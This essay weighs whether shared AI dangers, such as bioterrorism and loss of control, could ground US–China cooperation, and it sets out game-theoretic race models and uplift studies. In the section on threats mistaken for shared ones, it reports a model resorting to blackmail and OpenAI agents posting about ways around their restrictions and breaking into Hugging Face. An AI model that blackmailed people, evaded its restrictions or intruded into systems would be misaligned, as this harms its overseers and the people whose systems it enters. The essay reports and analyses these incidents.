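# Shared AI threats as a basis for US–China cooperation

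## The argument for cooperating against shared AI threats

The United States and China are the two leading powers in artificial intelligence (AI), and each wants to be ahead of the other. Some scholars, officials and company executives nonetheless argue that the two should work together against certain dangers of AI because those dangers would harm both. They usually mean terrorists who use AI to build biological weapons, hackers who use it to cripple power grids or hospitals, and AI systems that escape human control. Their proposals are forms of joint management, which means any deliberate coordination by the two governments to reduce such a danger, from a telephone warning to a binding limit. The idea is older than AI, as Washington and Moscow worked together during the Cold War to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. In September 2026, the American and Chinese presidents agreed on regular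 AI talks and a direct line for warnings about serious incidents.

### The two rivals and the technology

The United States and China have different strengths in AI. American companies, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, build most of the frontier models (the most capable AI models at a given time) and run them on the most advanced chips in a fast-growing stock of data centres. US export controls keep the best of those chips out of China. Chinese companies have instead pursued wide adoption of cheaper, openly published models, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), an Associated Press report. Some American firms now use these models, and the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, has called for more American open models to counter them.

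A model is open or closed depending on who holds its weights, the billions of numbers that its developer adjusts during training. Most American frontier models are closed. The company keeps the weights on its own servers, customers send in questions, and the company can refuse a request or cut off a user. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone with enough hardware can run the model, retrain it to stop refusing requests, and keep using it whatever the developer later decides.

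AI chips are processors that do huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of them, and governments can count and withhold chips far more easily than ideas. Distillation is a cheaper way to get a capable model. A developer puts a very large number of questions to a stronger model and trains its own model to reproduce the answers. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, faster versions, but the dispute is over distilling a competitor's models. Washington has accused China of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from American systems, and Beijing has replied that the United States wants a "monopoly of the AI industry".

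### What counts as a common threat

A common threat is a danger from AI that would seriously harm both countries and that is not simply the other country's power. The usual candidates are misuse, in which people deliberately use AI to cause harm; loss of control, in which AI systems act outside human control with no clear way to regain it; and proliferation, the spread of dangerous AI capabilities to more states, groups or individuals.

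Ronald Reagan made the argument for cooperating against a shared threat in its purest form. At a dinner in Geneva on 19 November 1985, he told the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, that news of aliens approaching on Halley's Comet to attack the Earth would unite all the peoples of the world, according to an interpreter's record, the U.S. State Department's *Impromptu Toasts by the Two Principals* (1985). Two weeks later, Reagan told pupils at a Maryland high school that he had said the same to the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, in private. Faced with a threat from another planet, he said, "We'd forget all the little local differences" (Reagan Library, 1985). Gorbachev later remembered a blunter exchange, retold by the military culture site We Are The Mighty, in which Reagan asked whether the Soviets would help if someone from outer space attacked the United States. Gorbachev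 answered "No doubt about it", and Reagan said "We too".

An alien invasion makes a clear case for cooperation because the threat comes from outside. Neither superpower would have made the invaders or could hope to profit from them, and Washington would have welcomed Soviet missiles fired at them. With AI, the rivals are building the source of the danger themselves because they want what it can do, so defending against it means holding back or letting a rival see their work. Thomas Friedman, a *New York Times* columnist, and Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive, favour cooperation, but they concede in their *New York Times* article *The one danger that should unite the US and China* that neither country will be eager to accept constraints that slow its AI industry. Experts also still disagree about how likely the worst AI outcomes are and how soon they might come, whereas nobody would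 dispute that an alien fleet overhead was real.

Another part of Reagan's speech offers a closer parallel to AI. Reagan described the Strategic Defense Initiative, his planned shield against ballistic missiles, as an insurance policy, and told the pupils that he could no more negotiate it away than barter with their future. Soviet leaders feared that a country with such a shield could strike first and escape retaliation. Nuclear war threatened both countries, and both leaders said so, but the Soviets still saw the American defense against it as preparation for winning it.

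When the countries building a dangerous technology are also rivals, they can easily mistake other fears for shared threats, most often their fear of each other. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) warns that authoritarian governments could soon use AI to repress their citizens on an unprecedented scale and to shift the balance of power, and concludes that the United States and its allies must stay ahead. That may be right, but this fear cannot be a basis for cooperation, because what reduces it in Washington increases the corresponding fear in Beijing. Mundie made the distinction in *The U.S. and China Have a Common Foe*, a New York Times column by Friedman. He said that the two countries had a common problem in the Soviet Union in the days of Nixon and Mao, and that the new one "is not another country; it's a technology".

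Other dangers affect only one side. Distillation erodes a lead that American companies paid for and gives Chinese companies a shortcut, so commercially it is an American grievance. The label of common threat can also be applied very broadly. Hai Feng (海风, 2026), a commentator for the state-run *Global Times*, accepted Friedman's view that AI out of control is a common enemy in *中美共同的两个敌人* ("The two common enemies of China and the United States"), then added "Taiwan independence" as a second, on the grounds that a war in the Taiwan Strait would shake supply chains and financial markets on which Americans also depend. Such a war would hurt both countries, but the enemy in the article is a political movement that Beijing opposes, and the remedy is for Washington to oppose it too. A fair test of any proposed common threat is whether the other government would describe it in the same words.

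The hardest confusion to spot concerns dangers that would hurt both countries but that each expects to start in the other's laboratories. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told a congressional committee about a model that resorted to blackmail. Clark (2025) testified that Americans can manage this kind of risk at home but "can't manage it in China", and his first recommendation was to strengthen chip export controls. Khalid (2026), in *U.S.-China AI Security Talks Need Shared Rules Not Grievances*, points to two incidents from the following year. OpenAI's agents turned a defunct German software wiki into a message board, where they posted some 18,000 times about ways around their restrictions, and nearly 700 agents from the same company later broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. No Chinese model, laboratory or engineer had a part in either incident. A danger that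 would hit both countries is a common threat wherever it begins, but a government that expects it to begin abroad will tend to ask the other side to slow down and see little reason to do so itself.

### The five premises

Advocates of joint management seldom set out their reasoning in full. It needs five premises:

1. Some harms from AI would hit both countries.
2. Neither country can prevent those harms alone.
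3. Both governments rank those harms high enough to pay a price for reducing them.
4. Some joint steps would reduce the harms without handing the other side an advantage.
5. Each government can believe that the other will do its part.

If all five hold, cooperation serves each country's own interest and doesn't require friendship. If the second fails, each country can protect itself without the other's help. If the third fails, the two will sign statements but won't change what they do.

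The least controversial of these claims is that some harms would hit both countries. A contagious engineered pathogen would spread across borders. Friedman's column, which also ran as *US, China have a common foe. It's not the USSR* (2026), describes "two guys in a cave" with a laptop, the latest AI models and a satellite link, who could attack any society's critical infrastructure. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) lists three serious risks of goading Beijing into a race for superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), of which losing control of such a system could be far worse than the others. The harm need not be equal, but a country that thinks it is better protected will do less to avoid it.

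The claim that neither country can prevent the harms alone is only partly true. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) lists risks that no single actor can manage among the standard reasons for rivals to cooperate, and cites American and Chinese agreements against money laundering through cryptocurrency. Yet a government can do a great deal by itself, such as testing its own companies' models, guarding their weights and repairing its own infrastructure. Washington could have tightened the rules on OpenAI's agents without Beijing's involvement. But a government cannot govern the other country's laboratories, so it remains exposed to the dangers they create. Once a Chinese developer publishes the weights of a model with dangerous skills, a terrorist anywhere can download them, and an American system that got loose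 on the internet could reach Chinese computers.

The argument assumes that both governments care enough about shared AI threats to make concessions to reduce them. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) looked for common concerns in 44 American and Chinese government and company documents, which they read in the original languages and coded line by line for the risks mentioned. Grading the overlap as strong, moderate or weak, *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* reports at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy. This is encouraging but thin evidence for the assumption, because similar language doesn't show what either side would give up. The researchers also collected the documents in April 2024, before President Trump revoked the Biden executive order that supplied much of the American material. Trump has repeatedly said that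 the nation that leads in AI "wins". The China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media, urges readers to judge Beijing's safety promises against the observable failures Beijing has left unresolved.

The model case of a joint step that favours neither side is the permissive action link, a device that prevents the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. The United States shared basic designs with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s. Bucknall and colleagues explain that this worked because both sides gained from preventing accidents and because the early devices were simple enough to describe without revealing weapons secrets. AI safety techniques are often harder to separate from capabilities or sensitive knowledge. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and developers train the model towards the ones they prefer, which can make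 it both safer and more capable. Testing whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon requires knowledge that would help build one, and either partner could plant a backdoor in jointly developed infrastructure. Bucknall and colleagues conclude that research on shared protocols and on verification (ways to check that the other side keeps its commitments) may suit rivals best. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) makes a similar distinction within testing. Under its proposal, the two sides could discuss how to organise red teams, the people who try to make a model misbehave so that its developer can fix the weakness, but would withhold specialist biological knowledge and the prompts that draw out sensitive data.

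Cooperation also depends on each side trusting the other. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told *Fortune* in September 2026 that a deal between the two presidents would not be hard: "This is like a one-page document." The unsigned analysis *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026) quotes the remark and replies "If only". A one-page agreement could be written quickly, but it would not let either government see inside the other's data centres. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, sets a lower bar, which is that each side sees enough of what the other fears, and what it is doing about it, to keep suspicion from becoming an excuse for recklessness. Even that much visibility can seem threatening. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that Jeannette Chu, formerly the senior export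 control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, called dialogue a matter of American "self-preservation", partly because it helps Washington understand China's vulnerabilities and "how to exploit" them. A Chinese official who read that would have some reason to share less.

How hard these last two premises are to satisfy depends on what the governments try to do. A government gives up little by warning the other about an escaped system, and the warning can be useful even if the receiver remains suspicious. A country that limits its training of new models could lose its lead if the other cheated, so such a limit needs reliable checks. In formal models of the rivalry, the results depend on how likely each side thinks cheating is.

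### Who defends the argument and who rejects it

Defenders differ mainly in how much they ask for. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, wants "AI safety in parallel", presented as modest and pragmatic. Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, sees a growing need for cooperation on AI and wants the two governments to build up their dialogue. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, wants them to share their concerns about loss of control and begin discussing how to moderate the speed of development. The Institute for Progress, a technology policy group, wants them to write joint guidelines for rapid growth in AI capabilities and prepare verification measures. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposes coordination among companies in democracies and with authoritarian governments,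 as far as verification allows. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, go furthest on shared development by asking both countries to back a single laboratory. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which holds that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, argues in *The Coalition* for an alliance to defeat that threat, much as states combine against a common enemy.

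Opponents seldom deny that a pandemic or a runaway AI system would hurt both countries. They mostly dispute premises 4 and 5 (advantage and good faith), followed closely by the governments' willingness to make the necessary sacrifices. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, argues that a slowdown would help Beijing. Force Distance Times' *Cooperate or Compete?* (2024) rejects AI cooperation because of earlier technology deals, beginning with a 2006 agreement that brought an American reactor design, the Westinghouse AP1000, to China. The National Institute for Public Policy, a US defence think tank, interprets China's proposal for a World AI Cooperation Organization as an attempt to build a rival to the British and American institutes that test frontier models.

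Some advocates of cooperation also hold views that make it harder to achieve. Amodei's essay calls for working with China on the pace of development while keeping the chip restrictions that slow China down. Amodei thinks the two belong together because a lead gives democracies room to be careful. China's foreign ministry responded by warning against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and the *Global Times* called the proposal a "Cold War playbook" for AI.

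## When a shared danger makes restraint rational

A shared danger gives two rivals a reason to hold back only if it is bad enough compared with what each hopes to win by pressing on. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show how bad the danger must be. Its models are crude, and nobody can measure their inputs for the United States and China, but they show which beliefs about AI lead to racing and which lead to restraint.

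### The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game

In the prisoner's dilemma, the police question two suspects separately and offer each a lighter sentence for betraying the other. Betrayal is dominant, meaning it is the better choice for each suspect whatever the other does. Both therefore betray, and both end up worse off than if they had kept silent. Many people see the AI rivalry this way. In their view, a country that races will win if the other holds back and will avoid defeat if the other races too. Promises are of little use here, because each side would want to break its own even if it were certain that the other would keep its word.

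In an assurance game, each side prefers restraint if the other restrains itself and racing if the other races. It is also called the trust dilemma or the stag hunt. The second name comes from a story by Rousseau in which hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, but any of them can leave to chase a hare. Each hunter prefers to stay if the others do. Everyone staying and everyone leaving are the game's two stable outcomes, or Nash equilibria, because in each of them no player gains by changing course alone. Only doubt about the others prevents the better outcome, in which everyone stays, so good evidence of their intentions can change the result.

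Robert Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, used both games to explain why states that only want to be safe still arm against each other. He argued that cooperation is more likely when being exploited does little harm, exploiting the other side gains little, mutual cooperation brings large benefits, mutual hostility does great harm, and each side expects the other to cooperate. It also helps if defence has the advantage over attack and if defensive weapons look different from offensive ones. A shared catastrophe favours restraint by making mutual racing more harmful and lone racing less attractive. But it also makes being exploited worse, because a country that holds back while its rival races suffers the catastrophe too.

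Arthur Stein's *Coordination and Collaboration* (1982) distinguishes two situations in which self-interested states have reason to stop deciding alone. In a dilemma of common interests, such as the prisoner's dilemma, separate choices leave everyone worse off than a joint choice would, yet each side is tempted to cheat. States then need what Stein calls collaboration, with formal rules and ways of catching cheats. In a dilemma of common aversions, the parties want above all to avoid a particular outcome, such as a collision between two ships heading straight for each other. Here they need only what Stein calls coordination, which can rest on a convention such as both ships turning to starboard. The convention is self-enforcing because neither captain gains by breaking it.

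The US and Chinese governments can both dread the same AI catastrophe and still be in a prisoner's dilemma, because a country that races may win. Talk of a common enemy obscures this incentive by making AI sound like a dilemma of common aversions, in which both sides need only coordinate to avoid a disaster. Two ships trying not to collide face that kind of problem, since neither captain gains anything by turning the wrong way.

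### A worked example

Suppose that the United States and China each choose between racing and holding back. Winning the race is worth 1 and losing it 0. A tie is worth 0.5, whether both race or both hold back. A catastrophe costs each country C, whoever causes it, so a C of 8 makes it eight times as bad as winning is good. Its probability is 10% if one country races, 15% if both do and zero if neither does. Each country's expected payoff is then:

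| What happens | Payoff | C = 3 | C = 8 | C = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| It races alone | 1 − 0.10C | 0.7 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| It holds back alone | −0.10C | −0.3 | −0.8 | −1.2 |
| Both race | 0.5 − 0.15C | 0.05 | −0.7 | −1.3 |

If the rival holds back, racing raises a country's prize from 0.5 to 1 but adds 0.10C to its expected loss, so racing is worthwhile only if C is below 5. If the rival races, racing too raises the prize from 0 to 0.5 but adds 0.05C to the expected loss, so it is worthwhile only if C is below 10. When C is below 5, each country does better by racing whatever the other does, and the two are in a prisoner's dilemma. When C is between 5 and 10, mutual racing and mutual restraint are both stable, as in an assurance game. When C is above 10, each country does better by holding back, even if it expects the other to race.

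When C is between 5 and 10, whether a country should hold back depends on how much it trusts its rival to do the same, and it needs less trust as the danger grows. With C at 8, a country that holds back gains 0.3 if its rival does too and loses 0.1 if the rival races, so it should hold back if it thinks the chance of the rival's restraint is above 25%. With C at 6, it would need to be two-thirds sure.

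The two governments may weigh the danger differently. Suppose one puts C at 8 and the other at 3. The unworried government races whatever the other does. The worried one can foresee this, and because 8 is below 10, its best reply is to race as well. One unworried government is therefore enough to prevent restraint, even though both would have preferred mutual restraint. The worried side ends up with −0.7 and the unworried side with 0.05, when each could have had 0.5.

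Anyone who wants mutual restraint has to persuade the less worried government. Making the more worried government even more worried wouldn't solve the problem, because with its C at 12, it would hold back alone and the other country would race unopposed.

### What the published models find

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from the premises of people who want the United States to race to build superintelligence. These are that the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. On those premises, they argue, a race is extremely dangerous. Rivals would have reason to attack the leading project before it was finished. A system able to defeat any army would also threaten its makers' survival if they lost control of it. Even if the winner kept control, a handful of its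 own people would have the means to overthrow its democracy.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma. In their illustration, each side gets 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. With those payoffs, a government should hold back if it sees a greater than one-in-nine chance that its rival will too, so checks on the rival can be far from perfect. They apply this argument only to projects aimed at superintelligence. They expect arms control for AI in general to fail because its civilian and military uses are nearly indistinguishable.

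Their conclusion depends heavily on the gap between 10 and 2, which makes winning the race worth only a fifth as much as not having one. A government that trusts its engineers to keep control won't accept that ratio. Katzke and Futerman themselves describe how such a government might reason. Suppose Washington sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if Washington doesn't. If it considers the two outcomes equally bad, it will build.

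*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches the best humans at every kind of mental work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start with the prisoner's dilemma that advocates of racing assume, in which a country's payoff is 4 for racing alone, 3 for mutual restraint, 2 for mutual racing and 0 for holding back alone. They argue that the winner may not be able to dominate anyone, since rivals could steal its model or sabotage its data centres, and that a race is more dangerous than its advocates admit. They therefore lower the payoff for racing alone to 3 and for mutual racing to 1. With these payoffs, racing is no longer always the better choice.

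That is correct, but only barely, because with the new numbers racing does as well as restraint against a restrained rival and better against a racing one. A government with any doubt that its rival will hold back would still race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against reading much into the exact figures. Their stronger argument is that a country that races makes its rival more likely to race, whereas one that holds back can still use deterrence and diplomacy to restrain its rival. They take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race.

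Two other models address that case. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) imagine two identical countries and assume that one of them will develop AGI. Each country chooses either a baseline path or a faster, less careful one, and if either chooses the faster path, both suffer the same extra loss. When the expected gain from being the only one to speed up exceeds that loss, the result is a prisoner's dilemma. Otherwise, it is stable for both to race or for both to hold back. Restraint is never dominant, however large the loss, because if one country races, both suffer the loss anyway, and the other would only reduce its chance of coming first by holding back.

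Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, draws the bleakest conclusion from the same point. Let V be the value of AGI, I the investment in it, D the damage from a catastrophe and π the probability that AGI turns out safe. In a winner-takes-all contest, the country that deploys first expects πV − (1 − π)D − I. The country that comes second expects −(1 − π)D, because the catastrophe would hit it too. The difference is πV − I, so going first is better whenever πV is greater than I, however large D is. Tan calls the conditions in which a country deploys despite expecting a net loss the "suicide region", and shows that this region grows as D does. In a nuclear standoff, by contrast, a country that doesn't strike first can expect to survive, so a more destructive war is a stronger deterrent.

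Whether Tan's result refutes the case for cooperation depends on when countries make the choice. As Tan explains, Abraham and colleagues model countries that are deciding whether to start a race, while Tan's countries are already in one and assume their rival will accelerate. The worked example contains both situations. If the probability of catastrophe were 10% whether one country raced or both did, the threshold at 10 would vanish, and no C would be large enough to stop a country that expected its rival to race. The threshold at 5 would remain, and two countries that trusted each other could still hold back. Much therefore depends on whether a second racer adds to the danger. It probably does, since a close competitor gives the leader a reason to skip safety tests.

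Tan also shows how fear of a catastrophe can speed up a race. A government that believes its own AI is more likely to be safe than its rival's has an extra incentive to go first. This "saviour premium" equals D multiplied by the difference between the two probabilities of safety. If D is 10 and the government puts those probabilities at 90% for its own AI and 80% for its rival's, the premium is 1, and it doubles if D doubles. Tan finds the same reasoning in the public statements of Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk. The US and Chinese governments each tend to expect disaster from the other's laboratories, so alarm about AI can push both to go faster.

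Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, allow one country to be ahead. Each state either races towards superintelligence or pauses to make it safe, and if the eventual winner has raced, the risk of catastrophe is 15%. They base that figure on surveys of AI researchers, between 38% and 51% of whom saw at least a 10% chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction. It is a judgement about opinion, and nobody has measured the risk itself. Their model produces four "strategic worlds":

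- **Preemption:** both states race.
- **Trust:** mutual racing and mutual pausing are both stable.
- **Safe Harmony:** both states pause.
- **Subversion:** the leader pauses and the laggard races.

When there is little uncertainty about what superintelligence requires, their formulas put evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest in the Trust world if C is between about 1.6 and 8.9 times the value of winning. Doubling that uncertainty lowers these thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because cutting corners no longer improves a country's chances of winning as much.

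When one state is ahead, the two states pause at different levels of C. If the front-runner has an 88% chance of winning when both behave alike, the same formulas imply that it pauses once C passes about 1.4, even if the laggard races. The laggard keeps racing until C reaches about 3.6, even if the front-runner pauses, because cutting corners is its best hope of catching up. This would make China, which is behind, the harder country to persuade. Yet *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* finds that so far only Washington appears to be promoting the idea of a race to superintelligence. The payoffs in such models don't show which government is actually the obstacle.

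### Races in which the players can watch each other

AI development goes on for years and lets each side react to the other, which a model with a single choice captures poorly. Abraham and colleagues also consider a race with many rounds, in any of which AGI might arrive. Until it does, both countries benefit from ordinary progress, and restraint can last if careful development brings larger benefits in the meantime. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, that interim advantage has to offset only a ninth of the net temptation to speed up. If the chance is 50%, it has to offset all of it. Restraint is therefore easier to agree on while AGI still seems distant, although the danger is also easiest to dismiss then.

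In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) go further and let two firms change speed at any moment. Safety research advances at a steady rate below the firms' top speed. A disaster that would end both firms' profits is possible only if the more capable firm goes beyond what safety research can handle. When the risk is low, racing is stable and lasting restraint is not. At intermediate risk, the firms may either race or settle into "pacing", advancing together at the speed of safety research. When the risk is high, pacing is stable and unconditional racing is not.

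Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain. A firm that keeps to the speed of that research gives up less growth, so a smaller danger is enough to justify it. In one example, safety research moves at half the firms' top speed, and both patterns are stable when the index of risk is between 0.5 and 1. If it moved at nine-tenths of top speed, the same formulas would put that range between 0.1 and 0.2.

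The model is also awkward for Washington, because its stable form of pacing requires the leader to give up its lead. The leader waits while the firm behind races until it catches up. Amodei, by contrast, wants the democracies to pace the frontier and keep their lead. In the model, a leader too far beyond the safe limit may prefer to race indefinitely.

Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain. Fudenberg and Koh consider firms whose new capabilities stay hidden for a time before deployment. A firm that cheats can then build a lead before its rival notices, and it keeps that lead even if the rival responds by racing. Pacing survives any delay when risk is high, and is unstable even without a delay when risk is low. At intermediate levels of risk, it survives only if the delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the delay by letting outside evaluators see their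 internal models. Governments would find that harder to accept, for reasons related to verification.

### Where the models fit badly

The models mostly assume that each country cares about its own results, but states may also care about relative gains, meaning what they gain compared with a rival. If both governments in the worked example cared only about the difference between their payoffs, C would cancel out because the catastrophe harms both equally, and racing would be dominant however large C was. A partial concern for relative gains is more realistic. If each government subtracted half of its rival's payoff from its own, restraint would become stable at a C of 15 instead of 5, and dominant at 30 instead of 10.

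Stein (1990), in *Why Nations Cooperate*, traces many international conflicts to states' concern with relative gains and is therefore pessimistic about arms control. He thinks it can play a role when one state is willing to accept a somewhat inferior position, but neither Washington nor Beijing has shown much willingness to do so. Relative gains matter less, however, as the danger grows. A government may tolerate a disaster that hurts its rival more, such as a wave of cyberattacks on badly defended hospitals. It has no such reason to tolerate human extinction, because neither country would come out ahead.

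Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests that the more one firm's progress hurts the other, the less the two gain by racing together, so pacing becomes sustainable at a lower level of risk. This holds only if each firm can immediately see and respond to the other's moves. If capabilities stay hidden, a rivalry over position makes a secret lead more valuable.

Abraham and colleagues assume that governments guide their countries' companies, but several American companies are also racing one another, and an agreement with China wouldn't by itself stop them. Fudenberg and Koh model firms, and suggest only in a footnote that their results might apply to competition between the United States and China. In their model, firms lose future profits in a disaster but ignore the harm to everyone else, so racing may be rational for a firm even when its country would be better off if it held back. The United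 States could use its own laws to bring firms' interests closer to the country's.

Tan proposes making developers liable for unsafe deployment, or giving the loser a share of the winner's prize. In Tan's formulas, the incentive to go first disappears as the loser's share approaches half. Within one country, courts and tax authorities could enforce such rules, though no court could collect damages after an existential catastrophe. No authority can enforce them between the United States and China, so each would have to trust the other to hand over part of its winnings.

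Uncertainty about C may be the most serious difficulty. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the same risks, and Roussel and colleagues treat C as an objective number that both sides share. But neither the harm a catastrophe would cause nor its probability is known, and the results change with both. If the probabilities in the worked example were a tenth as large, at 1% and 1.5%, the thresholds would rise from 5 and 10 to 50 and 100. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, has sliders for entering your own estimate of the probability of doom, and two well-informed readers could easily choose opposite extremes.

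Governments also have to guess each other's estimates. Suppose both put C at 8, but each believes the other puts it at 3. Each expects the other to race, so both race, although they agree about the danger. A government that wants restraint therefore has to make its concern believable to its rival. Stein points out that misperception can also produce cooperation that accurate beliefs would have prevented. A government that overestimates the danger might hold back even though its interests favour racing, but its restraint could end as soon as it revised its estimate.

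Whether restraint is rational also depends on other countries. *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (Oye, 1985) lists three circumstances that explain cooperation: the payoffs, the weight that states give to the future, and the number of players. Roussel and colleagues justify modelling two players by the concentration of computing power and talent, but expect that more players would make a pause harder to sustain. A third country matters most if it could win. If it only added a fixed amount of danger regardless of what the two rivals did, the thresholds in the example would not change. If it had a 20% chance of taking the prize while both rivals held back, mutual restraint would be worth 0.4 to each of them instead of 0.5, and would be stable only when C was above 6. Third countries can also give the leaders something to cooperate on. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General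 Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, finds that adding the risks of misuse, misalignment and proliferation to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation on nonproliferation.

### Why the type of danger matters

All these models concern dangers that the race creates. Terrorists who use AI are a different problem, because the two governments can often act against them without slowing their own AI development. Suppose that warning the other government about a plot would cut the chance of a catastrophe by one percentage point. To a government that puts C at 3, this is worth 0.03. If the warning reveals almost nothing about its own AI, the government might lose only 0.001 in advantage. It therefore gains by sending the warning, whatever the other side does, and would still gain if it subtracted half of its rival's gains from its own. Stein calls this a no-conflict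 situation, gives disaster relief as an example, and notes that states don't need joint rules to deal with it. With C at 3, the same government would keep racing even if its rival stopped, unless an enforceable agreement bound them both.

Some measures against terrorists require a larger sacrifice. If a country taking a measure gives up more than the 0.03 it gains, but less than the 0.06 the two countries gain together, each would rather the other took it. Both would be better off if they agreed to take such measures, but the agreement would need some assurance against cheating.

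Preventing loss of control may involve much greater sacrifices, because it can mean building less capable systems or building them more slowly, and the two countries are racing for capability. A limit on training requires each government to give up its chance of winning. Unless the limit can be enforced, accepting it makes sense only if both governments consider the danger grave enough and each believes that the other does too.

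## Terrorist use of AI to make biological weapons

Biological terrorism is the AI threat that people most often describe as shared. Brookings' *From Geneva*, by Ryan Hass and R. David Edelman, draws on seven years of unofficial US–China talks about AI and national security and discusses such terrorism as a concern for both sides. The case for cooperation is weaker, however, if AI adds little to what terrorists can already do or if each country can protect itself alone.

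An attacker has to choose an agent, obtain it, produce enough of it and release it so that people fall ill. Language models are most useful for the reading, planning and problem-solving involved. They can explain research that a beginner couldn't follow or suggest why an experiment failed. They help less with obtaining materials or with tacit knowledge, the manual skill that people learn by practice and find hard to write down. According to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), how much AI helps also depends on the user. Scientists from neighbouring fields may use it to fill gaps in their knowledge, while specialists mostly gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting.

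A biological attack would threaten both the United States and China much more clearly if the agent were contagious. People infected with a contagious virus can board a plane before they feel ill, and by the time doctors notice an unusual cluster of cases, the infection may have reached several countries, as COVID-19 did. A group that wanted to hurt only Americans, or only Chinese, would have no way to confine it. Anthrax and most toxins hardly pass from person to person, so an attack with them would do most of its damage where it took place.

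### What studies of uplift have found

Uplift is the extra ability that AI gives someone over what they could do with other tools, such as a search engine. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest laboratory test of uplift, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was of a type common in gene therapy. One group could use the internet but not AI tools. The other could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally detect dangerous requests.

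Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), and they did so about six days sooner. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI makes success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range runs from 0.74 (AI makes success less likely) to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

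This is good news, though less conclusive than it first appears. Experts and experienced forecasters had expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to finish. So few people in either group finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The researchers supplied a working laboratory and simplified some of the tasks, so real attackers would find the work harder, but the models tested are now more than a year old.

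*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares studies of this kind ("CBRN" stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). Several of its results appear here beside the 153-person trial:

| Year | Participants | Task | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 15 teams | Planning a biological attack | No significant difference |
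| 2024 | 30 experts | Mixed CBRN tasks | No significant difference |
| 2025 | 8 people | Laboratory work | No evidence of uplift |
| 2026 | 57 novices | Biology tasks on a computer | 4.16 times as accurate |
| 2026 | 153 novices | Laboratory work over eight weeks | 5.2% finished, against 6.6% without AI |

AI helps people much more with tasks on a computer than with laboratory work, and this help seems to have grown as models improved. In a 2025 trial, participants' scores rose by a factor of 2.53 with Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. In 2026, Anthropic gave biologists with doctorates a planning exercise about a catastrophic outbreak. Those with AI scored 0.64 on average and those without it scored 0.37, although none of the plans was fully workable. There seems to be no laboratory trial with trained biologists. This is a serious gap because they are better able than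 novices to spot a model's mistakes and act on its good advice.

In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments rely too much on tacit knowledge as a barrier. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. His case is weak evidence about viruses, but the 153-person trial gives their argument some support. Its designers had expected cell culture to be hard without a teacher, but more than half of the novices managed it even without AI.

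### How American companies judge and guard their models

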